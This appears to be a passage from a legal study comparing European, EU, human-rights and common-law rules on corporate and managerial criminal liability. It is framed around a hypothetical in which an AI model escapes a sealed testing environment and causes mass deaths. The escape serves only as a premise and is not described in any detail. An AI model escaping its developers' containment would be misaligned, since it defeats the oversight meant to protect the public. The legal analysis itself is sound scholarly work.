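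Many German lawyers still held that a company cannot be guilty at all. Others objected more narrowly that the bill abandoned the rule in the 1966 order that only the fault of a company's responsible people counts against it. The bill would have made a company answerable for an ordinary employee's offence if its managers' precautions against such offences were objectively inadequate. Section 130 also requires the managers' failure to take adequate precautions to be intentional or at least negligent.

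The bill's defenders could reply that inadequate precautions are the company's own fault, and that the bill still required an offence by a human being. In 2017, Kubiciel and Weigend, who both take company guilt seriously, had helped write an academic draft of a similar law.

The bill lapsed when parliament's term ended in 2021. Business groups had objected at least as strongly to the cost for smaller companies. No court ruled on the bill, so it remains unclear whether Germany's constitution would allow a sanction for organisational fault alone.

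### Italy's compliance models

Italy calls corporate liability under Legislative Decree 231 of 2001 "administrative", but criminal courts impose it, normally in the same trial as the individual defendants. A company can be liable only if someone in it committed one of a specified list of crimes in the company's interest or to its advantage. The burden of proof depends on that person's rank.

If the offender was a senior manager, Article 6 makes the company liable unless it proves that it had adopted and effectively applied a compliance model, meaning a system of rules and controls suited to preventing that kind of crime. The company must also prove that an independent internal body properly supervised the model and that the manager evaded it by fraud. If the offender was a subordinate, Article 7 makes the company liable only if the prosecutor proves that poor direction or supervision made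 the crime possible.

Unlike in Germany, good compliance can lead to a complete acquittal, but the requirement of fraud makes this difficult when the offender is senior. In version C the manager overrode the warning openly, so the company could hardly show that the manager had fraudulently evaded its controls. Even a company that proves its defence must hand over any profit from the manager's crime.

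The leading case arose from a fire at the ThyssenKrupp steelworks in Turin, which killed seven workers in December 2007. The company was planning to close the plant and had put off spending on fire safety there. On 24 April 2014 the Joint Sections of the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest criminal bench, upheld the company's liability, including a €1 million fine.

The company argued that Decree 231 unconstitutionally presumed its guilt. The judges disagreed. In their view, the prosecutor must prove that someone in the organisation committed the crime in its interest, and must identify the defects that make up the company's organisational fault. The company can then rebut this under Article 6. This reading is more consistent with the culpability principle than the text of Article 6, under which the company escapes liability "if it proves" its defence.

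The court also held that, for crimes of negligence, the required interest or advantage to the company concerns the careless conduct, not the seven deaths that resulted. A company therefore benefits if it saves money by neglecting fire safety, even if the resulting fire ruins it. The defendant's compliance model did not help its defence, in part because the body supervising the model included the manager in charge of safety, who would have been checking their own work.

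Article 8 keeps the company liable even if nobody has identified the offender. Rinaldini (2026), in *Intelligenza artificiale*, considers this particularly relevant to AI because different people develop, supply, configure and supervise a system, and each person's contribution can be hard to isolate.

But a case where the offender cannot be identified differs from one where no individual committed the offence. The official report on the 2001 decree gave the example of a crime with all its elements present that certainly came from the top of a company, although nobody could prove which director was responsible. On that reading, Article 8 does not apply in version B, because negligence is an element of the crime and no individual was negligent. Some Italian scholars read the article more broadly and require only that the conduct objectively fell below the standard of care. Their reading would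 cover version B, but it makes the company's organisational fault a complete substitute for individual fault.

### Italy's new AI safety offence

Italy has now added AI safety offences to the crimes for which companies can be held liable. Law 132 of 23 September 2025 instructed the government to create offences, intentional or negligent, for failing to adopt or update safety measures for AI systems, but only where the failure causes a concrete danger to life, to public or individual safety, or to state security. Maiello (2025), in *Prime riflessioni sulla delega al Governo nella L. 23 settembre 2025*, asked whether Italy was moving towards criminal liability for the acts of machines.

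The government carried out this mandate in Legislative Decree 160 of 9 September 2026, which took effect on 30 September, as reported in NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026). It inserted a new Article 437-bis into the criminal code. The article applies to people who design, train, produce, market or professionally use high-risk AI systems and omit technical safety measures or human oversight. (A second decree, number 179 of 7 October, adapts Italian law to the EU's AI Act more generally.)

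The basic offence requires intent. The draft that went to parliament in June 2026 also punished gross negligence ("colpa grave"), with the sentence reduced by a sixth to a third. Rinaldini, who wrote after the government's final approval in August, describes the same threshold. According to the government's explanatory report, printed in the Senato della Repubblica's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026), the aim was to punish only glaring breaches of the duty of care. AI changes quickly, and national, European and international technical standards overlap, so the government did not want every departure from a standard to be a crime. It took the threshold from a 2017 law on medical negligence.

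The 1988 rulings accept ordinary negligence, so Italy chose a stricter fault requirement than its constitution demands. Rinaldini supports this choice, arguing that punishing every technical error would have amounted to strict liability and could have driven the most prudent companies out of the market. She also worries that courts will interpret gross negligence so broadly that it has the same effect.

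The offence does not require anyone to be hurt, but the explanatory report says that punishment is "subordinate" to a concrete danger arising. Despite that wording, Italian courts are unlikely to treat the danger as an objective condition of punishability, because under Judgment 1085/1988 the offender's fault must extend to a danger that the safety measures exist to prevent, though not to the deaths that follow.

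According to NT+ Diritto, intentional offenders face one to five years in prison, or two to eight if they endanger the security of the state. The company pays a fine under the new Article 25-vicies of Decree 231. The draft set the fine at 600 to 1,000 units of €258 to €1,549 each, or about €155,000 to €1.55 million in total. A court can also revoke licences or exclude the company from public contracts and subsidies, but the drafters ruled out a ban on doing business as disproportionate.

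Studio Cataldi's *Dal rischio algoritmico al reato-presupposto* denies that Article 25-vicies makes companies strictly liable, because a manager or subordinate must first commit the offence in the company's interest or to its advantage. Under the logic of the ThyssenKrupp judgment, that advantage can be cheaper safety controls, lower staff costs or an earlier launch. This argument satisfies only half of the culpability principle, because it shows that a human being must be at fault, but the company's own fault still depends on Articles 6 and 7.

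The larger weakness is the offence's scope. Article 437-bis covers only systems classed as high-risk under the AI Act, and Rinaldini stresses that this depends on a system's intended purpose and actual use, for example in critical infrastructure or recruitment. A general-purpose model under internal testing may have no such purpose yet, so the article could fail to cover the escape in the test case, even though it would be far more dangerous than most high-risk systems.

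Prosecutors would then have to rely on older crimes, but Decree 231 makes companies liable for negligent manslaughter only if it involves a breach of workplace safety rules. In 2021 the Court of Cassation cleared the companies prosecuted over the Viareggio rail disaster, which killed 32 people, because it found that the deaths did not result from such a breach. The same problem could arise if a blackout killed thousands of people.

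Decree 160 also makes it easier for victims to get compensation. If a company has breached the AI Act, courts presume that the breach caused the damage unless the company proves otherwise. According to the explanatory report, claimants must still prove the breach and the fault.

### Finding an offender in France, Spain and the Netherlands

French law stays closest to borrowed fault. Under Article 121-2 of the criminal code, a company is criminally liable for offences that its representatives or organs, such as the board, commit on its behalf. For some years the Court of Cassation allowed judges to presume that one of them had committed the offence. Since 2011 it has generally required judges to identify the organ or representative responsible.

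Under French law, a manager's ordinary negligence can make the company guilty of a crime but not the manager. Since a reform in 2000, a person who only indirectly causes a death by carelessness commits a crime only if the fault was deliberate or especially serious. The reform did not extend this protection to companies. A company can therefore be convicted in cases that resemble version B except that somebody was slightly careless, but not in version B itself.

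Spain's Article 31 bis follows the Italian model, with separate rules for senior managers and subordinates and an exemption for companies with effective compliance programmes. Article 31 ter allows a conviction even if the court cannot identify the individual offender, provided it establishes that someone in the relevant position committed the crime. In February 2016 the Spanish Supreme Court split over the burden of proof. A majority of eight judges treated the lack of a culture of compliance as part of the company's offence, which the prosecutor must prove. The other seven thought the company should have to prove its exemption. The dispute would not arise over the deaths in the test case, because Spain cannot convict companies of homicide.

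Dutch law depends least on an individual offender. Under Article 51 of the Dutch criminal code, companies as well as people can commit crimes, but the courts must work out how. They use functional perpetration, under which the offender is whoever had control over the conduct and accepted it, even if someone else carried it out. In a 2003 case about liquid manure, the Dutch Supreme Court held that a court may attribute conduct to a company if this is reasonable, which it usually is when the conduct took place within the company's sphere. One relevant circumstance is that the company could decide whether the conduct occurred and accepted it, and acceptance includes failing to take reasonable care to prevent the conduct.

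The prosecutor must attribute the conduct to the company and also prove any intent or negligence that the offence requires. Dutch courts can infer these from the company's policies and decisions, or from a particular employee's state of mind. A careful company can plead the absence of all blame. The Dutch Supreme Court recognised this defence in 1916, when it held that a farmer's employee who had unknowingly delivered watered-down milk was not punishable. A Dutch court can therefore convict the company in version B and acquit it in version A.

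| Country | Must an individual have committed an offence? | Must the court identify the individual? | Company's position in version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Yes, a manager, if only by failing to supervise | No | No fine |
| Italy | Yes, on the narrower reading of Article 8 | No | Disputed, and limited to listed crimes |
| France | Yes, an organ or representative | Generally yes | Acquittal |
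| Spain | Yes | No | Acquittal |
| Netherlands | No | No | Conviction possible |

### Whether organisational fault is really fault

The borrowed-fault theory has the advantage that nobody doubts human beings can be at fault, but it makes a company's liability depend on things that have little to do with how well the company is run. A company with excellent controls is punished for the fault of one bad director, and a chaotic company escapes punishment because its disorder makes it impossible to blame anyone. The second problem may be worse in AI development, where many teams and suppliers contribute to the same system. A company could even reduce its exposure by dividing responsibility so finely that nobody knows enough to be at fault.

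Organisational fault removes that incentive, but critics suspect that it amounts to strict liability. After a disaster, it is easy to find a change to the company's procedures that would have prevented it. If a court treats the escape of an AI model as proof that the containment was defective, every company in version A will end up in version B. Critics also ask who could have acted differently. An organisation decides only through people, so if every person behaved reasonably, it is unclear what the company could have done wrong.

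Italy's Court of Cassation addressed the worry about hindsight in a judgment published in 2022, which cleared the construction company Impregilo. The company's chairman and chief executive had misled the market by altering a draft press release, so Impregilo would have lost under strict liability. The court held that a crime does not by itself prove that a compliance model was unsuitable. To hold a company liable, a judge must assess the model as it appeared before the crime and find that a specific defect in it made that crime possible or more likely.

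It is harder to say who could have acted differently. The best answer is that a company can do things no single team can. In version B, each team reasonably assumed that another had closed the gap, but the company could have had someone compare the teams' assumptions before the test. The employees who didn't propose this need not have been careless, since each had a limited view and job. But it is reasonable to expect this of an organisation that chooses to run dangerous tests and has the money and staff to make them safe. If even such a review could not reasonably have found the gap, the case belongs in version A and the company should be acquitted.

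This reply depends on the company having been able to know the standard in advance. Fire safety has detailed rules and a long history of accidents, so a court can say what a competent steelworks would have done. There is much less agreement on how to contain a frontier model. Until that changes, a court that relies on organisational fault may in effect invent the standard after the disaster, and the critics will sometimes be right.

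A statute must also avoid bringing back the need for an individual offender. Article 102 of the Swiss criminal code seems designed to do this, because it attributes a crime to a company when poor organisation makes it impossible to attribute the crime to a particular person. But in 2016 the Swiss Federal Supreme Court confirmed the acquittal of PostFinance, a bank accused of failing to prevent money laundering, because nobody had established that an individual there had committed the offence with the necessary intent. The case concerned a neighbouring paragraph of the article, but the paragraph on poor organisation also requires a complete underlying crime, which creates the same difficulty. To reliably punish a company for its own fault without proving an individual's crime, a legislature would have to impose the duty of safe containment on the company itself and define the offence as the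 company's negligent breach of that duty.

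## Judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and the EU Court of Justice

A legislature could go further than an offence of negligent breach and punish a company or its managers for the disaster itself, whether or not anyone was negligent. The German and Italian constitutional courts would not allow this for managers, but two European courts give legislatures more freedom. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg decides whether any of 46 states has violated the European Convention on Human Rights. The Court of Justice in Luxembourg interprets European Union law, often at the request of a national court.

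Neither the Convention nor the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights mentions the culpability principle. Lawyers have to look for it in the presumption of innocence (Article 6(2) of the Convention, Article 48 of the Charter) and in the rule that only the law can define crimes and penalties (Article 7 of the Convention, Article 49 of the Charter).

### Punishing an objective fact

The leading Strasbourg case began at Roissy Airport near Paris in July 1979. Amosi Salabiaku went to collect a parcel of food from Zaire but left with a padlocked trunk that had no name on it, although an airline official had advised him not to take it. Customs officers forced it open and found 10 kilograms of cannabis under a false bottom. Two days later, a parcel of manioc flour, palm oil, pimento and peanut butter with his name on it turned up in Brussels.

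The Paris Court of Appeal acquitted Salabiaku of illegally importing drugs because it thought he might have made an honest mistake. But it upheld a fine of 100,000 francs for the customs offence of smuggling, which also carried up to three months in prison. The Customs Code deemed anyone in possession of contraband liable. The accused could escape liability only by proving force majeure, for instance that it had been absolutely impossible to know what the package contained.

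In *Salabiaku v. France* (1988), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found no violation. It held that states may, "under certain conditions", "penalise a simple or objective fact as such", whether or not the offender was negligent, but it didn't say what the conditions were. It was more specific about presumptions, which states must keep within reasonable limits that take into account how much is at stake and preserve the accused's ability to mount a defence.

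The French courts had stayed within those limits because they weighed the evidence and did not apply the presumption automatically. They pointed out that Salabiaku had ignored a warning and could have checked the trunk. The ruling is therefore weak support for punishing someone who took every precaution.

In 2011 the court considered the case of a 15-year-old boy who had pleaded guilty in England to rape of a child under 13, an offence with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. Prosecutors accepted that he had believed the girl, who was 12, to be 15 because she had told him so, but under English law his belief was no defence. He spent about five months in detention before the Court of Appeal replaced his sentence with a conditional discharge.

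The applicant in *G. v. the United Kingdom* (2011) argued that *Salabiaku*'s "reasonable limits" on presumptions must include a right not to be convicted without blame. The European Court of Human Rights rejected the complaint as inadmissible. It said Article 6 did not allow it to dictate whether an offence should include a blameworthy state of mind. The limits on presumptions did not apply because the statute contained no presumption. The prosecutor had to prove every element, and knowledge of the victim's age was not one of them.

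This means that, oddly, the harsher law receives less scrutiny under Article 6. If a statute presumes that an AI developer was negligent and lets it prove otherwise, the presumption must be reasonable, but Article 6 imposes no such requirement on a statute that makes negligence irrelevant. The court did examine the boy's conviction under Article 8, which protects private life, and took the lenient sentence into account. A manager who ran a dangerous test could hardly rely on that article.

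### The mental link in the Italian confiscation cases

A second line of cases, under Article 7, supports the opposite conclusion. It began with a case about a building complex at Punta Perotti, on the coast at Bari, for which the municipality had issued permits. Italian courts later decided that the buildings were illegal, but acquitted the people responsible because the permits and the obscure legislation had led them into an unavoidable error. The courts confiscated the land and buildings anyway, without compensation.

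In *Sud Fondi and Others v. Italy* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights found that Italy violated Article 7 by confiscating companies' land and buildings after their directors had been acquitted because of an unavoidable mistake about the law. Article 7 does not mention fault, but it refers to people being held "guilty". The court reasoned that punishment requires an "intellectual link (awareness and intent)" showing some responsibility in the offender's conduct. It also considered it inconsistent to require clear criminal laws and then punish someone who could not have known the law. In *Varvara v. Italy* (2013), which concerned a confiscation ordered after the time limit for prosecution had passed, the court added that a system that punished people for another person's offence would be "inconceivable".

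The Grand Chamber, the highest formation of the European Court of Human Rights, returned to the subject in *G.I.E.M. and Others v. Italy* (2018). The court's press release on the judgment, *Confiscation of land over unlawful site development* (2018), describes the four companies and one man who complained. G.I.E.M. lost about a hectare of land next to the Punta Perotti site, although nobody had prosecuted the company or its representatives. Two other companies complained that the authorities had taken not only the plots with buildings but also an area 14.5 times as large.

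The European Court of Human Rights decided that the confiscations were penalties, whatever Italian law called them, because criminal courts had to impose them and their purpose was to punish and deter. By fifteen votes to two, it found a violation of Article 7 for all four companies. They had not been parties to any proceedings, and most had lost their land because of what their representatives or shareholders did. By ten votes to seven, it found no violation for Mr Gironda. The Italian courts had found every element of the offence in his case and had dropped the case only because the limitation period had expired.

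The Grand Chamber endorsed the requirement of a mental link, but added that this does not rule out "certain forms of objective liability stemming from presumptions of liability". It repeated the sentence from *Salabiaku* about punishing an objective fact, and said that a state goes too far when a presumption makes it impossible for people to exonerate themselves.

The Grand Chamber said that Articles 6 and 7 both protect the right not to be punished without personal responsibility, including a mental link, and it applied the Article 6 case law on presumptions to Article 7. This makes it hard to reconcile the two lines by arguing that Article 6 governs how a trial is run while Article 7 governs what the state may punish. That distinction would explain the English case, because the boy did not rely on Article 7.

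A better explanation is that the state may presume fault but may not punish people who prove they were not at fault. Salabiaku had a defence available but failed to prove it, whereas the Italian courts accepted that the builders at Punta Perotti were blameless and confiscated their property anyway. On this reading, the Convention requires roughly what Japan's Supreme Court required in 1957, when it presumed an employer's negligence but let the employer disprove it.

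The English case is consistent with requiring a mental link only if that link can be very weak. The boy intended the act and was mistaken only about a fact that made it a more serious crime. If that is enough, the requirement would give little protection to an AI developer, which also intends to run its test and is mistaken only about what will follow. The Grand Chamber's judgment is later and carries more weight, so the fuller requirement is more likely to prevail. But in these Italian cases the court never overturned a conviction from a proper trial on the ground that the offence required no fault.

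The European Court of Human Rights has remained suspicious of automatic punishment. In *Petrignani and Others v. Italy* (28 May 2026), it criticised a confiscation order that automatically made offenders liable for their co-offenders' shares of the proceeds. The applicants had committed crimes, however, so the case offers little guidance on people who are not at fault.

### When strict liability is proportionate

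The Court of Justice uses the term "strict criminal liability" and assesses such liability for proportionality. In *Hansen* (C-326/88, 1990), a driver for a Danish haulage firm had broken EU rules on driving and rest times. Danish law allowed a court to fine the employer even if the employer had neither intended the breach nor been negligent. The Court of Justice accepted this, holding that strict liability is proportionate if it encourages people to comply with the rules and the rules serve a public interest important enough to justify it. The Court found that road safety and drivers' working conditions were sufficiently important interests.

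*Ebony Maritime* (C-177/95, 1997) concerned the tanker *Lido II*, which was carrying petroleum products across the Adriatic in 1994, during the embargo against Yugoslavia. It took on water and headed for the coast of Montenegro, then part of Yugoslavia. Military forces stopped it and took it to Italy, where the authorities moved to confiscate the cargo. The owners objected that the penalty did not depend on fault. The Court of Justice held that such a penalty was not in principle incompatible with Community law, and stressed that the embargo served a fundamental interest because it was meant to end a war and massive violations of human rights.

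The court looked more closely at the size of the penalty in the case of a Hungarian lorry driver. Inspectors examined 15 discs from his journey recorder and found that one did not show the final kilometre count. The count was on the bill of lading, so he had nothing to gain from leaving it out. Hungarian law imposed a flat fine of 100,000 forints (about €332), almost the average monthly net pay.

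In *Márton Urbán v Vám- és Pénzügyőrség Észak-alföldi Regionális Parancsnoksága* (2012), the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that a driver could be liable for breaking a rule even if he was not at fault. But it found the system of fines disproportionate because it ignored the facts of his case when setting the penalty. Authorities must be able to take account of the circumstances and reduce the amount.

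Version A of the test case, in which the company took every reasonable precaution, most resembles the Reindl case, which concerned contaminated poultry. Ute Reindl managed a branch of an Austrian food retailer where an inspector took a sample of vacuum-packed poultry meat in 2012, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Lebensmitteleinzelhändlern kann eine Sanktion auferlegt werden* (2014). The meat contained salmonella, which a shop manager cannot see through the packaging, and the authorities fined her. According to Michl's *Mere Retailers May be Penalised for Salmonella Contaminations in Fresh Poultry* (2017), the Court of Justice nevertheless held that national law may penalise a business that only distributes contaminated food. It left the national court to check that the penalty was proportionate.

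### Whether these rulings extend to ruinous penalties

A government defending strict punishment for AI disasters would rely on *Ebony Maritime* to argue that if the wish to stop a war can justify taking a tanker's cargo from an owner who may be blameless, the wish to prevent thousands of deaths can surely justify a very large fine. Under the court's test, strict liability is easier to justify when the public interest is greater, and few interests are greater than preventing a catastrophe.

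But under the legal test it also matters whether strict liability encourages compliance, and here the analogy is weaker. EU law, as the Court of Justice of the European Union noted, defined precisely what the Hungarian driver had to write on his disc, so he could comply by writing it. A haulage firm can change its schedules, and a shop can test its poultry or stop selling it. In version A, the AI company has already done everything reasonable, so the threat of punishment could influence it only by making it give up the test. A ban or a licence might achieve that more fairly.

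The size of the penalty also matters. The EU Court of Justice requires a penalty to be proportionate to the infringement, and the European Court of Human Rights limits presumptions more strictly when more is at stake. It is unclear whether a penalty should be measured against the harm or the offender's blame. A fine of several billion euros is small relative to losses of $500 billion, but enormous for a company that did nothing wrong. In the Hungarian case, harm and blame were both slight, so the court did not have to decide between them.

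None of the four EU Court of Justice judgments concerned a prison sentence. The English case did involve detention, but the conviction survived the Article 6 challenge only because the court declined to review the content of the offence. It would therefore be rash to infer from fines for lorry drivers and shop managers that a state may imprison a careful engineer for ten years.

### Companies and their managers' offences

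The Court of Justice is stricter about whether the accused can defend itself. A Bulgarian prosecutor accused the manager of a company, Delta Stroy 2003, of evading about €5,800 in value added tax. While her trial was pending, the prosecutor asked for a separate penalty on the company, which could reach one million leva (about €511,000). The judge had to assume that the manager had committed the alleged offence, but could examine whether the company had gained an unlawful advantage, how large it was, and how the company and the advantage were connected to her and the offence.

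In *DELTA STROY 2003* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that penalising a company for its manager's alleged offence, without letting the company dispute that the offence happened, manifestly violated the presumption of innocence and the rights of the defence. The company cannot rely on its manager to dispute the offence, because their interests may conflict. The need to collect tax did not justify the restriction, and nobody had shown that it was necessary to prevent widespread impunity. VATupdate's *ECJ confirms rights of defense in VAT penalties against legal persons* (2025) describes the court's later order on nearly identical Bulgarian questions (C-336/24).

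The ruling gives a company a fair chance to contest its manager's guilt. It does not require any fault by the company beyond that.

On 29 January 2026 the EU Court of Justice went further and held that EU law forbids Austria from requiring proof of an individual's guilt before fining a company for breaking money laundering rules (C-291/24). The Austrian financial regulator had fined a bank, Steiermärkische Bank und Sparkassen, for breaking these rules. Austrian case law allowed this only if the regulator formally accused an individual, named that person in its decision and found the person culpable. *Prior Accusation of a Natural Person Not Required* (Kanstinger, 2026) explains that the court rejected these conditions because the money laundering directive makes companies liable in their own right and the conditions would weaken the deterrent effect of the penalties.

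Kanstinger adds that the company's liability still depends on what people did or failed to supervise, and sees the judgment as a continuation of *Deutsche Wohnen*, a 2023 ruling on data protection fines. The court therefore did not introduce liability without fault. But where an EU directive requires companies to be punishable, a member state is not free to limit their liability with whatever conditions it thinks the culpability principle demands.

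### The dispute over a European culpability principle

Scholars disagree about whether this case law establishes a European culpability principle. The European Criminal Policy Initiative, a group of criminal law professors, argued in a 2009 manifesto that EU criminal law must respect the requirement of guilt. Supporters usually derive the principle from human dignity and the presumption of innocence, both of which the Charter protects. Some Italian scholars found further support in *Sud Fondi*, where the Strasbourg court read a mental element into Article 7.

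The best legal argument for the principle of no punishment without fault combines the two courts' case law. Article 52(3) of the Charter gives Charter rights at least the meaning of the corresponding Convention rights, and Article 49 of the Charter corresponds to Article 7 of the Convention. If Article 7 requires a mental link, so does Article 49, and the Court of Justice would have to reconsider *Hansen*.

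Sceptics can point out that the Court of Justice of the European Union had an opportunity to endorse the requirement of a mental link in its Bulgarian judgment, but did not mention it. The court cited *G.I.E.M.* twice, relying on the passage that requires a prior finding of personal liability and the one that lets states punish an objective fact. Several European countries have long had offences that require no fault, which makes it hard to present the German principle as a common tradition. In the case of the 15-year-old boy, Britain's House of Lords unanimously held that the presumption of innocence does not concern the mental element of a crime.

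An older judgment, *Käserei Champignon Hofmeister* (C-210/00, 2002), gives neither side clear support. A German company had exported cheese containing vegetable fat, which its supplier had concealed. The company lost its export subsidy and had to pay a penalty. It invoked the rule of no punishment without fault, but the Court of Justice held that the rule did not apply because the penalty was not criminal. This implies that the rule does apply to criminal penalties, although the Court had accepted a criminal penalty without fault in *Hansen* twelve years earlier.

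The cases establish a narrower principle than the one in German law. Nobody may be punished for someone else's offence, or without a real chance to contest the accusation. The European Court of Human Rights has not settled whether a careful defendant must also be acquitted, and the EU Court of Justice has so far held that acquittal is not required.

### A possible conflict with the German constitution

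This difference could lead to a conflict if the EU adopted a directive requiring every member state to imprison managers whose AI systems cause mass deaths, regardless of fault. The EU may set minimum rules for crimes where this is essential to enforce a policy it has harmonised, and AI safety could be such a policy. The EU Court of Justice might uphold the directive under *Hansen*, although this is far from certain because the directive requires prison sentences. The German Federal Constitutional Court, which counts the culpability principle as part of Germany's constitutional identity, could still declare the directive inapplicable in Germany.

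Each court would regard its own position as final. The EU Court of Justice holds that EU law takes precedence even over national constitutions, because otherwise it would differ from country to country. The German court holds that the EU has only the powers that Germany's constitution allowed it to receive, and that these cannot include a power to violate human dignity. The European Commission could sue Germany for breaking EU law, but no European court can annul a German judgment.

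The conflict would probably not get that far. A government that thinks a proposed directive would harm fundamental aspects of its criminal justice system can suspend the legislative process and take the matter to the heads of government. The German court ruled in 2009 that Germany's representative may use this "emergency brake" only on parliament's instructions. Negotiators would know about the problem and could add a negligence requirement.

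The courts can also avoid a clash. In 2015 the EU Court of Justice told Italian judges to ignore time limits that let serious tax fraud go unpunished. Italy's Constitutional Court objected that this could violate a supreme principle of the Italian constitution, and in 2017 the EU court accepted that Italian judges need not comply if doing so would breach the principle of legality. But a national court can also openly defy the EU court, as Germany's Constitutional Court did in 2020 when it refused to follow a judgment on the European Central Bank's bond purchases. The Commission began proceedings against Germany in 2021 and dropped them within months.

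For companies, a less open conflict between EU and German law is more likely. EU directives often let member states choose between criminal and other fines, so Germany could keep its regulatory fines. But these require a culpable offence by a manager, though the manager need not be identified. If an EU law on AI made companies liable in their own right, as the money laundering directive does, the reasoning in the Austrian bank case could call that requirement into question. The German order of 1966 would then be an obstacle to dropping the requirement, if the order's protection of companies holds against EU law at all.

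### The test case in Strasbourg and Luxembourg

In version A, a statute that presumed negligence and allowed a due diligence defence would satisfy both courts, and the careful company could use the defence to win an acquittal. The outcome under absolute liability is harder to predict. The EU Court of Justice would probably accept a fine on the company if the judge could reduce it to reflect the company's care. Before the European Court of Human Rights, the company could invoke *G.I.E.M.*, which confirms that companies have rights under Article 7, but the state would answer that it had prosecuted the company for its own offence and given it a full trial. A manager facing prison has a stronger claim, because the disaster was as unavoidable for the manager as the legal error was for the builders at Punta Perotti. The manager should win, but the English decision makes this uncertain.

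Neither court is likely to object to convicting the company in version B, where precautions were inadequate but no individual was to blame. The European Court of Human Rights has not explained what a mental link means for an organisation, but its Grand Chamber required that defendants have an opportunity to exonerate themselves, and a company that can defend its precautions in court has one. The Austrian bank case removes the need to name a culpable person only where EU law already makes the company liable. Even then, some failure of conduct or supervision must connect the company to the breach.

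In version C, both courts would allow the state to punish the manager who overrode the warning. The state could also punish the company, but only if the company can itself dispute the manager's guilt. This could matter at trial, where the manager might say that the directors had demanded the test by a certain date, and the company might say that the manager hid the warning from them. If the manager pleaded guilty in return for a lighter sentence, the court trying the company could not simply take that plea as proof of the company's guilt.

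## Judgments and statutes in common law countries

Legislatures in common law countries have some freedom to punish people without fault, as the English conviction of the 15-year-old boy illustrates, but less than is commonly believed. Courts in England, the United States, Canada and Australia all presume that a crime requires fault. Outside Canada, this is mainly a rule for interpreting statutes, and a legislature can displace it by writing clearly enough. The limits on imprisonment without fault are firmer. Companies have much less protection, and American companies are already criminally liable for employees' crimes even if the company took every reasonable step to prevent them.

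### England's presumption of fault

Stephanie Sweet, a schoolteacher, rented a farmhouse in Oxfordshire and let out its rooms after she went to live in Oxford. In June 1967, while she was away, police searched the house and found cannabis and LSD. Magistrates fined her £25 for being concerned in the management of premises used for smoking cannabis, although they accepted that she knew nothing about it.

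In *Sweet v Parsley* (1969), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, quashed a defendant's conviction. Lord Reid said that when a statute is silent about fault, courts presume that Parliament did not mean to "make criminals of persons who were in no way blameworthy". But he added that if the statute's words clearly create an absolute offence, "that is an end of the matter".

The Privy Council's *Gammon (Hong Kong) Ltd v A-G of Hong Kong* (1984) set out when a court may find that a statute displaces the presumption of mens rea by implication. After part of a structure collapsed on a Hong Kong building site, prosecutors charged the contractor and two managers with departing materially from the approved plans, but did not show that they knew the change was material. Lord Scarman said that the presumption is particularly strong for offences that are "truly criminal". It yields only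 if the statute clearly implies strict liability and deals with an issue of social concern, such as public safety. Even then, strict liability must serve the statute's purpose by making people more vigilant. The Privy Council found these conditions met, although the offence carried up to three years in prison.

An offence of causing an AI disaster would concern public safety, but it would have trouble meeting the other conditions for strict liability, because causing thousands of deaths is truly criminal and a company that already takes every reasonable precaution cannot become much more vigilant.

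*Pwr v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2022), a UK Supreme Court case, concerned three men who had carried flags of the Kurdistan Workers' Party, a banned organisation, at a demonstration in London. The statute made it a crime to carry an article in a way that aroused reasonable suspicion of supporting such an organisation. The judges held that prosecutors had to prove the men knew they were carrying flags, but not that they knew what the flags stood for. The maximum sentence was six months. The judges also said strict liability was inappropriate for a neighbouring terrorism offence with a maximum of 15 years, for which Parliament had written a defence into the statute.

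A long maximum sentence makes English judges less willing to infer strict liability, but it does not limit what Parliament may enact. If a statute expressly made managers of AI companies liable to imprisonment regardless of fault, an English court would have to apply it. The court could declare the statute incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights, but the statute would remain in force.

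### Public welfare offences in the United States

American courts also start from a presumption of fault, with an exception for public welfare offences. An early example is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Balint* (1922), in which the defendants were accused of selling derivatives of opium and coca leaves without the required order forms, an offence that carried up to five years in prison. Prosecutors did not allege that the defendants knew what the drugs were. The court held that this was not necessary, because Congress had weighed the injustice to an innocent seller against the danger to innocent buyers and had chosen to protect the buyers. The court also said that punishing someone who does not know the facts that make an act illegal does not violate due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair treatment by law.

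In *Morissette v. United States* (1952), the U.S. Supreme Court explained why public welfare offences are an exception to the usual requirement of intent. Joseph Morissette had taken three tons of rusting bomb casings from an Air Force practice range in Michigan and sold them for $84. He said he had thought they were abandoned, but the trial judge ruled that this was no defence to stealing government property and sentenced him to two months in prison or a $200 fine. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction. Justice Jackson wrote that public welfare offences usually carry small penalties and do little damage to a person's reputation, while theft is an old and infamous crime for which judges had always required intent.

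In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court treated a severe penalty as evidence that Congress intended to require fault. Police found a rifle in Harold Staples's home that someone had modified to fire automatically. Possessing an unregistered machine gun carried up to ten years in prison, and Staples said he had not known that his rifle was one. The court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew. It distinguished an earlier case about hand grenades, reasoning that grenade owners should expect strict regulation, while Americans have long owned guns lawfully.

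The court also noted that even its public welfare cases had required defendants to know that they were handling something dangerous. For example, a shipper who mistook acid for distilled water would not be guilty of shipping acid without the proper papers. A frontier AI developer would find it hard to rely on this limit. Writing software is traditionally lawful, as owning a rifle is, but a company that tests a model inside a sealed environment evidently knows that the model may be dangerous.

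None of these rulings prevents Congress from expressly abolishing the fault requirement. The Supreme Court has enforced a constitutional limit only rarely, as in 1957, when it reversed the conviction of a woman in Los Angeles who had not known that the city required people with felony convictions to register.

### Managers as responsible officers

American law comes closest to punishing blameless managers in food and drug cases. Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, a court can convict a manager who had the authority to prevent or correct a violation but did not, even if the manager did not know about it or take part in it.

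The responsible corporate officer doctrine began with the prosecution of Joseph Dotterweich, who ran a Buffalo company that repackaged drugs and shipped some with false labels. The jury convicted him but not the company. In 1943 the US Supreme Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four, reasoning that the statute put the risk on a person "otherwise innocent but standing in responsible relation to a public danger". His sentence was a small fine and 60 days' probation.

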